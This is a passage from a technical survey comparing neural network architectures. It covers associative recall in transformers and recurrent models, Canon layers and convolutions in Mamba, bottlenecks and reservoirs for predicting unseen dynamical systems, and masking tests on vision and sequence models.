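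The larger models in part 4.2 show how much the ranking can depend on this component. The figures in this table are averages over the 13 standard benchmarks, and the second in each cell is for a version with Canon layers added. Every recurrent model keeps its built-in convolution.

| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 57.7 / 58.9 | 66.9 / 67.7 |
| GLA | 56.9 / 59.7 | 67.6 / 68.0 |
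| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 / 59.4 | 68.0 / 68.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 58.1 / 58.1 | 67.3 / 67.2 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, adding Canon layers moves GLA from last place to first and Mamba-2 from first to last, though the layers increase the number of parameters by less than 0.2%. Many of the differences between designs are too small to rank them firmly, since Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate but not the random seed. But most of Gated DeltaNet's lead over GLA disappears once both models have Canon layers. An experimenter who tested only the versions without Canon layers could easily have credited that lead to Gated DeltaNet's correction step.

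With up to 4,000 unrelated tokens, even the weaker transformer of each size beat every recurrent model of that size, with or without Canon layers. Attention therefore remains the best explanation for the recall gap, though smaller components also have large effects within the transformer family. Adding Canon layers to the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer and using rotary encoding less together raised its recall with 4,000 unrelated tokens from 39.8% to 93.1%.

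### Mamba's preference for asymmetric solutions

A short convolution can also determine which of two rules a network learns. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, trained networks on sequences in which a number comes before two of the symbols 1 to 4. Each symbol stands for an operation, and the network usually has to apply both operations to the number. The pair 3 4 has its own rule instead, and the pair 4 3 never occurs in training.

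Suppose 3 means "add 5", 4 means "add 1" and the special rule for 3 4 is "subtract 2" (the numbers are invented). Given 50 followed by 4 3, a network could combine the two operations and answer 56, or treat 4 3 like 3 4 and answer 48. Both answers fit the training data, just as both rules did in the bracket experiment.

In almost every setting where Mamba learned the task, it combined the operations. To find out why, Chen and colleagues blocked every path by which the SSM could pass information about the number and the two symbols to later tokens. The outputs hardly changed. They then took the vectors the convolution produced for a sequence with the pair 4 3 and inserted them into sequences with other pairs. For nearly every pair, the output changed to the one for 4 3. The convolution was therefore carrying the information, and the SSM contributed very little.

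Setting all the convolution's weights to 1 made Mamba favour the symmetric answer. A convolution with weights 1 and 2 would turn 3, 4 into 3 + 8 = 11 and 4, 3 into 4 + 6 = 10, but with equal weights both give 7. This drastic change removes most of the local information about order, so the network can hardly avoid treating the two pairs alike. The result shows that Mamba's original preference depends on unequal weights, but not that they are its only cause. The size of the initial weights also mattered, and at one setting where the standard Mamba learned neither rule, adding a positional encoding led it to the symmetric one.

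A second task supports the same diagnosis. The network reads five different orderings of three numbers, then one of those orderings reversed, and has to report which one was reversed. Mamba fit its training data perfectly but did no better than chance on new sequences. A transformer solved the task, and so did a Mamba with positional encoding and a direct path around the convolution. The SSM can therefore do this matching when it receives the original tokens. When Chen and colleagues put a convolution in front of a transformer's attention, the transformer developed a similar bias toward combining operations.

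The networks in these experiments were small and the tasks artificial, so the preference may be weaker in large models. But anyone who compared only a standard Mamba with a standard transformer would probably have attributed the preference to recurrence.

### Similar scores from different mechanisms

Arora and colleagues studied small two-layer networks that had learned associative recall with 32 pairs. They replaced the relevant key in the input with a wrong one, which made the networks fail. They then restored the original internal vector at one position between the two layers and tested whether the networks recovered the correct answer. The figures are the average probability that each network assigned to the correct answer.

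| Network | Original input | Wrong key | Vector restored at the value | Vector restored at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

The attention network uses its first layer to copy each key to the position of its value, and its second layer to look the value up. Mamba brings the answer to the question's position within its first layer. In that layer, the short convolution usually moves information about a key to the position of the next key, and the SSM retrieves it from there. Mamba didn't learn the task at all without a convolution that reaches at least one token back.

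Both mechanisms can generalise. In another task, a grammar generated the strings, so a key and its value could be any distance apart. Arora and colleagues left a fifth of the question–answer combinations out of training. The best attention network scored 95.6% on familiar combinations and 68.1% on new ones. Mamba did less well on the new ones but still clearly generalised, and each network used the same mechanism for new combinations as for familiar ones.

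Two networks with similar recall scores can therefore have different biases, which may only show on other kinds of input. The same architecture can also learn different mechanisms. Mamba could learn the grammar task without its convolution, and it then used two layers much as attention does.

### Tuning, longer training and hybrids

Some of the recall gap in smaller experiments may come from poor tuning. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that recurrent models learn recall only within a very narrow range of learning rates, while transformers tolerate a wide range. With good tuning, a one-layer Mamba learned to recall, but a one-layer transformer did no better than guessing. But in *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), raising or lowering the learning rate threefold did not improve the long-range recall of a Gated DeltaNet with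 a small state.

Longer training might also narrow the gap. Allen-Zhu attributes the deficit to slow learning, and doesn't rule out that recurrent models would recall reliably within 4,000 tokens after ten times as much training, or with better data. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough. With 2,000 unrelated tokens, the best recurrent score at any size was 73.3%, and the best at 8 billion parameters was 68.2%. But the smaller models had trained on longer contexts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

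Hybrid models keep some attention layers because recurrent layers are weaker at recall. Allen-Zhu cites a 2024 study by Waleffe and colleagues in which adding attention to Mamba-2 models of 8 billion parameters improved their ability to look up numbers in a phone book. We would expect this result if the attention layers do the lookup, but Allen-Zhu did not test that directly. A direct test would vary the share of attention layers and measure recall of the birth years.

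### Opposite rankings on recall and state tracking

Whether transformers or recurrent networks learn better depends on the task, in a way that fits their designs. On running sums with a label at each item, LSTMs needed far fewer examples than transformers and stayed accurate on sequences twice as long as those in training. On copying, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent network, and the LSTM failed just beyond its training lengths. Transformers also took the lead on running sums when the steps came after the input, which turns the task into lookup.

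External memory supports the same point, because it takes over the looking up. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) begins by extending the counting argument to any task whose range of likely outputs keeps growing, such as adding ever longer numbers. A model with a fixed-size state eventually fails at such tasks, even if it writes out its reasoning, because everything it writes has to come from that state.

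They then proved that a fixed-state model can generalise to any length if it can repeatedly read from and write to an external memory, and if its training examples show suitable steps. In the proof, the memory handles recall, so the model only has to track which stage of the procedure it has reached. At each step, it reads one symbol from the memory and uses the stage and the symbol to choose its next action. There are finitely many combinations of stage and symbol, so the model can learn what to do for each one from short examples.

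The experiments support this. Malach and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to five digits step by step, using a tool that moves a pointer through the text and reads the digit under it. Mamba and an LSTM then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while transformers failed to extrapolate. After training on multiplication of numbers with up to 10 digits by one- or two-digit numbers, Mamba was still perfect at 1,000 digits. With one-digit multipliers, the transformer Pythia scored 79% at 20 digits and close to zero beyond that. Mamba extrapolated much less well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where it trained on 8 disks and reached 49% accuracy on 12.

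In the most realistic test, Malach and colleagues trained a Mamba and a Pythia to fix a bug in programs of up to 16 files by imitating coding agents. Both models had 1.4 billion parameters and were pretrained on The Pile. When they imitated an agent based on a larger language model, Pythia did better on small programs and Mamba did better on programs larger than any in training. Mamba also did better on large programs after imitating an agent that changed a few files at a time and reran the code. But Mamba failed on large programs after imitating an agent that printed every file before writing all the changes, which requires remembering the whole program.

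Mamba's performance on larger programs therefore depended on whether the method required it to remember everything at once, as expected from its fixed-size state. Pythia's weakness on these programs has another possible cause, since they exceeded its 8,192-token training context. Malach and colleagues tried rescaling its positional encoding to compensate, with mixed results, so part of Mamba's lead may come from how Pythia encodes position rather than from attention itself.

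## Predicting unseen dynamical systems with and without a bottleneck

A fixed-size state hurts recall because it can't hold everything the network has read. But limiting what a network can carry might help when most of the numbers in the data are redundant. Suppose ten sensors record a system with only three underlying variables, which together determine what the system does next. If everything has to pass through three units, the network can predict well only by recovering those variables or something equivalent to them. This would also remove most of the noise. If the sensors have independent noise of equal size, keeping only the three directions in which the system moves removes 70% of the noise variance.

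Networks that only have to copy their input provide some of the simplest evidence on whether such a layer also helps on unfamiliar data.

### Copying unfamiliar inputs

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to copy images, with a handwritten 7 as the only training example. A network can fit that example perfectly either by copying every input or by producing the same 7 whatever the input. None of the networks had a bottleneck, so all could represent exact copying.

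What they learned depended on the architecture. Convolutional networks with up to five layers copied most images fairly accurately, while those with 20 layers always produced the 7. Networks of intermediate depth did neither, and mostly picked out edges. Deep fully connected networks also leaned towards the constant 7. For a single fully connected layer, Zhang and colleagues proved that the trained network computes:

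f(x) = x_∥ + R x_⊥

Here x_∥ is the part of the input x that lies along the training image, x_⊥ is the remainder, and R is a random matrix left over from the starting weights. If the training image is (1, 0), the network maps the input (3, 2) to (3, 0) plus R applied to (0, 2). The second term is noise because training has corrected the network only along the direction of the training image.

A stack of linear layers can represent the same functions as a single one if no layer is narrower than the input. Yet the deeper linear networks tended towards the constant 7, while the single layer didn't. Adding a linear layer can therefore change which solution training finds without changing the functions the network can represent.

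More data overcame some of these biases but not all. After training on 60,000 digits, a 20-layer convolutional network copied other kinds of images reasonably well, but a ten-layer fully connected network still failed to.

A narrow layer prevents an autoencoder from copying every input, but the autoencoder may still copy inputs that don't resemble its training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved this for linear autoencoders. Suppose that all the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that the code is a single number. The best code is the average of the two coordinates, which the decoder then outputs twice. This autoencoder turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5) but reconstructs the much more distant point (1000, 1000) perfectly, because the bottleneck limits the directions in which its reconstructions can vary, but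 not how far they can be from the training data.

Non-linear autoencoders can do something similar. Bouman and Heskes trained one with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched the codes for images that it reconstructed well. They found one that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, against 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. Such images turned up only in some runs, depending on the random seed and the choice of digits.

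A bottleneck should therefore help under distribution shift if the new data vary in the same few directions as the training data, and hurt if they vary in other directions.

### Three hidden variables in ten dimensions

Rajpal and Goodman tested a bottleneck on prediction, using six systems with three variables each. They trained on three chaotic systems (Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B) and held out two more chaotic ones (Chen and Sprott A) and a periodic one (Lissajous). At each time step, they converted the three variables x_t into ten numbers:

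X_t = R x_t + noise

R is a random matrix that sets the orientation of the system's path in ten-dimensional space without distorting it. The network had to predict X_{t+1}. The tests used new orientations of the training systems, as well as the held-out systems.

The network begins with a reservoir, a recurrent network whose random weights never change. This one has 500 units:

Y_t = (1 − h) Y_{t−1} + h tanh(U Y_{t−1} + V X_t + b)

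U, V and b are fixed weights, and h sets how quickly the state Y_t changes. A linear bottleneck layer then computes Z_t = W_z Y_t, and a linear readout layer predicts X_{t+1} as W_out Z_t. Backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change, trains W_z step by step. Ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, sets W_out in a single calculation.

Rajpal and Goodman plot the losses with and without the bottleneck but don't give numerical values. The network fitted its training data without the bottleneck, but it generalised to new rotations and held-out systems only with the bottleneck. They conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for this generalisation.

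The result is weaker evidence about OOD accuracy than it seems. With the bottleneck, the loss on held-out systems was typically about the same as on new rotations, or slightly lower. If the training rotations were drawn at random, new rotations come from the same distribution, so failing on them is an in-distribution failure. The uniform-gap explanation would then predict that the network without a bottleneck also fails on the held-out systems. The held-out Chen system is also less new than it sounds, because its equations have the same terms as the Lorenz equations with different coefficients.

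### Is narrowness the cause?

The loss on new rotations and held-out systems fell steadily as the bottleneck layer widened to ten units, the width of the input, and rose only slightly beyond that. This suggests that the bottleneck doesn't work by isolating three hidden variables, because we would then expect three units to be about the best width.

The fall follows from linear algebra. The readout stays fixed at test time, so with k units in the bottleneck, all predictions lie in one k-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional space. On average, that slice contains k/10 of the variance of a randomly rotated system. With three units, the network must therefore miss at least 70% of the variance in new rotations on average, however well it has trained. Three units could be enough for a single rotation but not for many, just as the autoencoder trained on the diagonal can't reproduce (1, 0).

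A bottleneck of ten or more units does not restrict what the network can represent. Together, the two linear layers multiply Y_t by W_out W_z, a 10 × 500 matrix, and every matrix of that size is the product of some W_out and W_z. Without the bottleneck, the readout is a single 10 × 500 matrix, so both versions can represent the same functions. They also have almost the same number of trained weights (5,100 with ten bottleneck units and 5,000 without a bottleneck). The difference in loss must therefore come from how training determined the matrix, as in Zhang and colleagues' linear networks.

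The two versions trained differently. The bottleneck is the only layer that backpropagation trains, so removing it leaves only the ridge regression. With the bottleneck, training ran for 100 epochs on random rotations, but Rajpal and Goodman don't say how many rotations the ridge regression had on its own. The number matters because ridge regression with a small penalty finds the linear readout with nearly the lowest possible squared error on its training data. Given enough rotations, it should do about as well on new ones as any linear readout, including one with a bottleneck in front of it. Its failure suggests that it had too few rotations or an unsuitable penalty. The reservoir's settings may also have suited the bottleneck better, because Rajpal and Goodman tuned them once, on new rotations, and used them in every experiment.

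A control would need to vary compression and learning separately. It could use a trained layer of 500 units, which wouldn't compress because it is as wide as the reservoir, and a ten-unit layer that compresses with frozen random weights. Both should be compared with ridge regression alone, using the same rotations and tuning each version separately. If the 500-unit layer generalised as well as the trained ten-unit one, compression couldn't be the cause. Loss rises only slightly beyond ten units, which suggests that the 500-unit layer might generalise nearly as well.

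Rajpal and Goodman argue that even the wider layers learn a compact representation, because their activity stays close to three dimensions and resembles the true variables. But apart from noise, each system's input is already three-dimensional, so a layer that passed the input along would show much the same activity.

It is also possible that the network learned very little about the systems. A simple way to predict the next value of a smooth series is to continue in a straight line:

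predicted X_{t+1} = 2X_t − X_{t−1}

This rule works for any smooth system at any rotation, and it needs all ten dimensions. In their main comparison, Rajpal and Goodman sampled each system 20 times in the time its correlation with its own past took to fall to 1/e (about 0.37). For a sine wave sampled at that rate without noise, the straight-line rule is wrong by at most 0.4% of the wave's amplitude. A network that had learned something like this rule would do best at a width of ten and predict held-out systems at least as well as familiar ones. It would probably also fail to continue a series from its own predictions, as Rajpal and Goodman say their network does. Comparing the network's loss with the straight-line rule's would show how much the network has learned beyond that rule.

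### A reservoir without a bottleneck

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, used a reservoir with only a ridge-regression readout, essentially Rajpal and Goodman's network without the bottleneck. It generalised, though to a different kind of shift. Their main example is the Duffing system, with position x and speed y:

dx/dt = y, and dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

The system behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a valley with two dips, at x ≈ −3.16 and x ≈ 3.16. A 75-unit reservoir learned from ten trajectories that all ended in the left-hand dip. It then received the first ten observations of each new trajectory and continued from its own predictions. The reservoir located the right-hand dip and usually predicted correctly which dip the ball would end in, except near the boundary between the two outcomes.

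This worked only when the training trajectories were varied enough. With starting positions and speeds drawn from −10 to 10, the reservoir did about as well as one trained with some trajectories ending in each dip. With a range of −4 to 4, it predicted the second resting point near 1.11 instead of 3.16. Adding more trajectories from a narrow range didn't make up for the lack of variety.

A wide range helps, probably because a ball released far out can roll through both dips before it settles, so the training data can include motion on both sides even if every ball ends up on the left. The test therefore requires less extrapolation than predicting motion in one dip from training data confined to the other.

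Norton and colleagues also studied a pendulum swinging above three magnets, where tiny differences at the start can change which magnet it ends up over. They trained a 2,500-unit reservoir on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet. It predicted the right magnet for 67% of new trajectories, compared with 47% for guessing the magnet nearest the pendulum when the forecast began.

A reservoir therefore doesn't need a bottleneck to generalise to unseen parts of a system. These tests kept the same equations and coordinates, so they don't directly contradict Rajpal and Goodman's result on rotations. But they show that ridge regression on a fixed reservoir can generalise when its training data are varied. This makes it more plausible that a lack of variety caused the failure without a bottleneck.

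### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Rajpal and Goodman also found that the loss was lower when the main components of the bottleneck's activity better predicted their own next values. This correlation between what a layer contains and how well the network performs doesn't show that the network relies on that content.

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested this distinction using conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system moves. For a frictionless pendulum with angle θ and speed ω, the conserved quantity is the energy, ½ω² − g cos θ. They trained a small network to predict the pendulum's next state and found that a linear formula could recover the energy from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit).

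They then changed the energy stored in the activity and measured the effect on the output. If h(s) is the activity for state s and u is the direction that encodes energy, they replaced h(s) with:

h(s) + u (u · h(s′) − u · h(s))

This gives the activity the energy value of another state s′ and leaves everything else unchanged. If the network uses the energy, its output should change with the difference in energy between s and s′. The correlation was −0.01, so the network's prediction did not respond to the change. The correlation was 0.97 when Liao and Cao instead used the same activity to read out the pendulum's turning point, which depends on its energy.

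The second result isn't surprising, because a readout for an energy-related quantity has to use energy. The first result could underestimate how much the network uses energy, since the edit may miss other copies of it. But predicting the next state requires only the angle and speed, not energy as a separate quantity. Recurrent networks and transformers also gave near-zero correlations on this task, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the architecture.

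The test most relevant to OOD accuracy compared 12 models on a task with a misleading shortcut. The conserved quantity was recoverable from all 12 with an R² of 1.00, but six scored 0.14 out of distribution and the other six scored 1.00. The main finding is that recovering the right quantity from a network doesn't show that the network will generalise. A score based on the editing test was −0.13 for the models that failed and +0.66 for those that succeeded. Liao and Cao report that this score correlates with OOD accuracy at 0.97, but the two groups are so far apart that any measure that separated them would correlate highly.

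They also trained a pendulum network with a two-unit bottleneck. A linear formula using the two units explained almost none of the variation in energy (R² of about 0.003). The units evidently held the angle and speed, which determine the energy through a non-linear formula. A bottleneck keeps what the training objective requires, in whatever form suits that objective, which need not be the quantity a physicist would choose. In Rajpal and Goodman's network, masking parts of the bottleneck would give better evidence of what the network uses than comparing the bottleneck with the true variables.

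### Recurrent dynamics and varied training data

Larger models also predict unseen systems without a narrow layer. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) introduced DynaMix, a recurrent model with about 10,000 parameters, in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*. They trained it on 34 systems with three variables each and tested it on 54 others. As in Tang and colleagues' filtering task, the model receives a record of each new system's past but no further training.

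DynaMix combines the predictions of ten small recurrent networks, called experts. Each has a state z of 30 numbers:

z_t = A z_{t−1} + W φ(z_{t−1}) + c

Here A is diagonal, W is a full matrix and c is a constant vector. The function φ sets negative values to zero for two of the state's 30 numbers and leaves the other 28 unchanged, so each expert is close to a linear state-space model. Another part of the network compares the current state with the record to set each expert's weight. The system has only three variables, so the 30-number state doesn't compress them.

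Small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, so nobody can predict the exact path for long. Hemmer and Durstewitz therefore ran the forecasts for 10,000 steps and compared their overall shape and frequencies with those of the true system. DynaMix did clearly better than several much larger forecasting models. To find out why, they changed one part at a time:

| Change to DynaMix | Long-run forecasts of unseen systems |
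|---|---|
| A different piecewise-linear recurrent network as the expert | similar |
| LSTMs, simple recurrent networks or reservoirs as experts | worse |
| Training only on systems of the Lorenz type | worse |
| Standard training in place of sparse teacher forcing | worse |
| Fewer than five experts | worse |

Sparse teacher forcing replaces the predicted values in the state with the true ones at regular intervals during training, here every ten steps, so that errors can't grow too far. It suits piecewise-linear networks particularly well, which may be part of the reason the LSTMs did worse. All the experts in the table are recurrent, so recurrence alone can't explain DynaMix's success, and the comparison doesn't show whether a model without recurrence would do worse.

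The evidence for varied training data is stronger, because Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) changed the variety while holding the architecture and the amount of data fixed. They trained Panda, a transformer with 21 million parameters, on simulated chaotic systems. The eight training sets had equal total length but ranged from about 156 systems with 128 starting points each to about 20,000 systems with one starting point each. The error on 9,300 unseen systems fell steadily as the number of training systems rose.

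Panda has no narrow layer either, since it turns each stretch of 16 values into a vector of 512 numbers. Its training data also included random linear mixtures of each system's variables, which resemble Rajpal and Goodman's rotations. Panda and DynaMix show that a bottleneck isn't generally necessary for predicting unseen systems.

Which of the two models does better depends on the test. Lai and colleagues found Panda more accurate than DynaMix point by point, but acknowledge that DynaMix better captures the long-run shape of a system. Hemmer and Durstewitz found DynaMix clearly better in the long run and about level with the strongest competitors over ten steps, even though Panda had been trained on variants of their test systems. The distinct-bias explanation would predict this kind of reversal, with recurrence favouring the long run. But the models also differ in size, training data and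 objective. Panda was trained to be accurate over a fixed number of steps, which may explain its weakness in the long run.

A comparison between two transformers supports this caution. Lai and colleagues also fine-tuned Chronos, a general forecasting transformer about the same size as Panda, on the data Panda was trained on. The table shows the average distance between each model's forecasts and the true distribution of states (lower is better).

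| Forecast steps | Panda | Fine-tuned Chronos |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.93 | 4.72 |
| 2,048 | 5.63 | 5.62 |
| 3,584 | 6.39 | 6.05 |

Panda forecasts better than Chronos over short stretches and worse over long ones, although it does better at every length on a separate measure of frequencies. Lai and colleagues explain that Panda's long forecasts drift towards the average, while Chronos repeats stretches of the record it was given. Repetition keeps a forecast looking like the true system even when the details are wrong. They attribute the difference to the training objective, since Chronos learned to predict categories of values rather than the values themselves. Two models can therefore swap rank between short and long forecasts without one using attention and the other recurrence.

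## Masking tests: removing part of the input or of the internal state

Chronos forecasts partly by repeating stretches of its input, but an error score alone doesn't show that. Suppose two networks both perfectly predict a sine wave that repeats every 20 steps. One computes the next value from the last two values, and the other copies the value from 20 steps earlier. Masking can distinguish them, because each network fails only when the values it uses are hidden.

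A masking test can therefore distinguish between networks that have the same accuracy. Each mask is also a small distribution shift, so networks that are equally accurate on complete inputs should lose equal amounts of accuracy if the uniform-gap explanation is right, whereas the loss should depend on their designs if the distinct-bias explanation is right.

The test needs a task in which the visible part of the input still determines the answer. If a mask hides one random bit of a parity string, the answer is equally likely to be even or odd. Every architecture then drops to chance accuracy, so we learn nothing about any of them from the result.

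### What each design predicts

The simplest case is a state-space model whose state is a single number:

h_t = a h_{t−1} + b x_t

If the input is zero for k steps, each step multiplies the state by a, so a fraction aᵏ of the original content remains. After ten such steps, 35% remains if a = 0.9 and 90% if a = 0.99. The half-lives are about 7 and 69 steps, respectively. If the length of the gap is available to later layers, they can scale the state back up, but this also magnifies any noise (by a factor of 2.9 for a = 0.9 and ten steps).

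With a fixed multiplier, old content fades at the same rate whether or not the steps are blank. In Mamba the multiplier depends on the current item, so a blank has its own multiplier. If training included blanks, Mamba could learn to hold its state through them. Otherwise, the multiplier for a blank is a side effect of training on other items. The same applies to an LSTM, where the gate f_t replaces the multiplier a. An LSTM's gates also depend on its previous state, so it could respond to the same blank by keeping one memory and discarding another.

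In a transformer, an old item doesn't fade, but blanks can compete with it for attention. Suppose the needed item's score is 5 higher than each blank's, and ignore all other items. With k blanks, the needed item gets this share of the attention:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + k)

That is 94% with ten blanks and 13% with 1,000. A long gap therefore does some harm, though the loss isn't exponential.

When some inputs are masked, an autoencoder with a bottleneck should also make errors on the visible ones. Suppose ten sensors all show the same value v, the code is their average, and the decoder outputs the code ten times. If a mask sets three sensors to zero, the code becomes 0.7v, so all ten outputs are wrong, including those for the seven visible sensors. A network that copied each sensor separately would be wrong only about the three masked ones.

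| Network | How much is hidden | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a bottleneck | error grows with the share hidden and spreads to visible inputs | little effect if the inputs are redundant | no added error per step if it encodes each step separately |
| LSTM | large loss if the hidden items would have changed the state | items that change the state matter most | little loss if the gates hold the memory, exponential loss if they leak |
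| SSM with fixed multipliers | large loss if the hidden items would have changed the state | recent items matter most, because older ones have faded | exponential loss, at a rate set by the multipliers |
| Transformer | little loss while the needed items are visible | only the needed items matter, however old they are | gradual loss as blanks take up attention |

These are predictions from the designs, and training could produce networks that violate them.

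### A mask is itself unfamiliar input

The main flaw of masking tests is that the network may never have been trained with masks. Its accuracy may then drop because the mask is unfamiliar, even if it doesn't need the masked content.

Even with the one-number state, the choice of mask determines whether the same network seems to lose its state, drift or keep its state perfectly. Let a = 0.9 and b = 1, and let the inputs average 1, so that the state averages 10. Suppose the state is 5 when a gap of ten steps begins. Filling the gap with zeros leaves a state of 1.74. Filling it with the average input leaves 8.26, because the state moves towards its average. Deleting the ten steps leaves the state at 5.

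Deleting part of the input, which seems the most natural way to mask it, has different effects in different architectures. In a transformer, an experimenter can delete an item and keep the position codes of the others, so the gap remains detectable. A recurrent network gets no sign that a time step is missing. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the experimenter has to fill the deleted region with other values. Training with masks brings them into the training distribution for any architecture, but it also produces a different network from the one under study.

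### Photographs with missing patches

In the best-known masking experiments, from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and set a random selection of them to zero. With half the squares removed, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, scored 70%. DeiT models kept about 60% accuracy with 80% of the picture removed, and the larger DeiT-B scored 37% with 90% removed.

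Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that ResNet-50 was responding to the mask itself. When they blacked out squares, it tended to classify pictures as mazes, crossword puzzles or cartons, whatever the pictures showed. By the time a quarter of a picture was missing, its predictions had little to do with what was left. Blacking out unimportant regions first also changed its predictions quickly. Its errors on masked pictures therefore don't establish that attention can work from fragments and convolution can't.

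They compared several ways of removing a region. Filling the squares with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels gave much the same result as filling them with black. Blurring did less harm, but a blurred region still shows roughly what was there. The vision transformer treats each square as a separate item, so they could delete squares altogether, and most of its answers then stayed the same. It also did much better than the ResNet when they blacked out squares for both, so deletion accounts for only part of its advantage.

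Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with half the squares missing from every picture. This greatly reduced the ResNet's problem and hardly changed the transformer's behaviour. Much of the ResNet's collapse therefore came from the unfamiliar black squares, not from losing what they covered. Neither network had trained on missing squares before this, so the experiment does show that they generalise differently to this shift, but not that the ResNet relies on more of the picture.

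Training methods are another possible cause. In *MixPro* (2023), the same DeiT-S did better at every level of missing squares after training with a different form of data augmentation. Jain and colleagues used the same simple augmentations for both of their networks, so differences in augmentation can't explain their result, but they trained the two with different optimiser settings.

Tests on more recent networks show that convolution itself isn't the problem. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a wider range of published models. The models included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design; Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows; and VMamba, a state-space model that scans the picture along four paths.

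| Network | Complete picture | Half hidden, 16-pixel squares | Half hidden, 8-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8% | 88.8% | 58.1% |
| ViT-B (standard vision transformer) | 97.5% | 89.2% | 40.0% |
| VMamba-B | 98.0% | 90.9% | 58.3% |
| Swin-B | 97.6% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The networks score within 1.3 points of each other on complete pictures but up to 91 points apart when half the picture is hidden, so no single curve fits them all. ConvNeXt, which uses convolution, and ViT-B, which uses attention, score almost the same on the larger squares. ResNet-50 is also convolutional, so its failure must come from something it doesn't share with ConvNeXt.

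The size of the squares also matters. With 8-pixel squares, ViT-B falls far behind ConvNeXt-B. A likely reason is that a standard vision transformer reads the picture in 16-pixel patches. Masking in 16-pixel squares leaves about half of these patches untouched. With 8-pixel squares, each patch contains four squares that the mask may hide, so only about one patch in 16 stays whole, or about 12 out of 196. ViT-B's good score on the larger squares therefore depended partly on a mask that happened to match its patches.

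These were published models with different training histories, and ViT-B had extra pretraining on a larger set of pictures. Results also vary within a family. VMamba-S is slightly more accurate than the smaller VMamba-T on complete pictures (97.9% vs. 97.4%) but clearly less accurate when half of the larger squares are hidden (78.4% vs. 86.5%).

Malik and colleagues also removed increasing numbers of pixels along VMamba's reading direction. If VMamba's internal state fades as it reads, the position of the missing pixels should matter, but VMamba and ConvNeXt both performed well, while the standard vision transformers performed poorly. This test doesn't isolate the effect of fading, because VMamba reads the image along four paths, and the last square on one path is the first on another.

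### Correcting for the mask afterwards

Vision transformers can also have this problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of one that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but labels the scan healthy when other regions are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible.

They measure the bias by how far masking changes the mix of answers. If p_c is the share of complete inputs that the network assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked ones, the measure is:

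Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c)

The measure is zero if masking leaves the share of scans given each label unchanged. If a network labels half of all complete scans healthy, a value of 0.17 would mean that it labels about 78% of masked scans healthy. The measure can miss errors, because a network could mislabel every masked scan and still have the right overall shares.

Sridhar and colleagues left the network unchanged and added a correction to its output scores z:

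z′ = Wz + b

They fitted W and b so that the corrected answers on masked inputs matched the original answers on complete ones. On one set of medical images, this cut the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling the squares with the average colour cut it only to 0.097, and changing the transformer so that it ignored the missing squares cut it to 0.150. Retraining on masked images did best on the brain scans.

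The correction uses only the output scores, so it can't recover information about the picture that the scores have lost. Its success means that much of the measured bias was a systematic skew in the answers, and that the scores still contained useful evidence. The correction could serve as a control when comparing architectures. If a difference between networks disappears after each gets its own correction, it was probably a difference in skew. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on architecture.

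### Hiding values in a number sequence

Number sequences allow a cleaner test than photographs, because an experimenter can choose masks that leave the answer fully determined. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences in which each value depends on the two before it:

q_t = a₁ q_{t−1} + a₂ q_{t−2} (mod 127)

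With a₁ = a₂ = 1, a sequence that starts 1, 2 continues 3, 5, 8, 13. The first two values determine the rest, so a network could predict each later value from those two or from the most recent values. Both methods give the same answers on valid sequences.

In one setting, each sequence followed one of two rules, and the network had to infer which. Chen and colleagues replaced the first six values with random ones, generated two more with one of the rules, and had the networks predict the ninth. The last four of these eight values were enough to identify the rule and apply it. All five networks were right at least 98% of the time on each rule, so they were predicting from the most recent values.

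The networks still used the earlier values to some extent. When the researchers varied the fifth value and kept the three after it fixed, accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 99.6%, depending on the network and the rule.

In another setting, a tag before each value named the rule to use at that step, so the researchers could randomise every value and check whether the network still applied the named rule to the last two. All four networks trained on complete sequences did so every time. The researchers then trained four more networks with 10% masking, which removed single values, and tested them on complete sequences. Two of these also passed. The other two followed the rule with a₁ = a₂ = 1 only 29% and 59% of the time, although they still applied the other rule perfectly.

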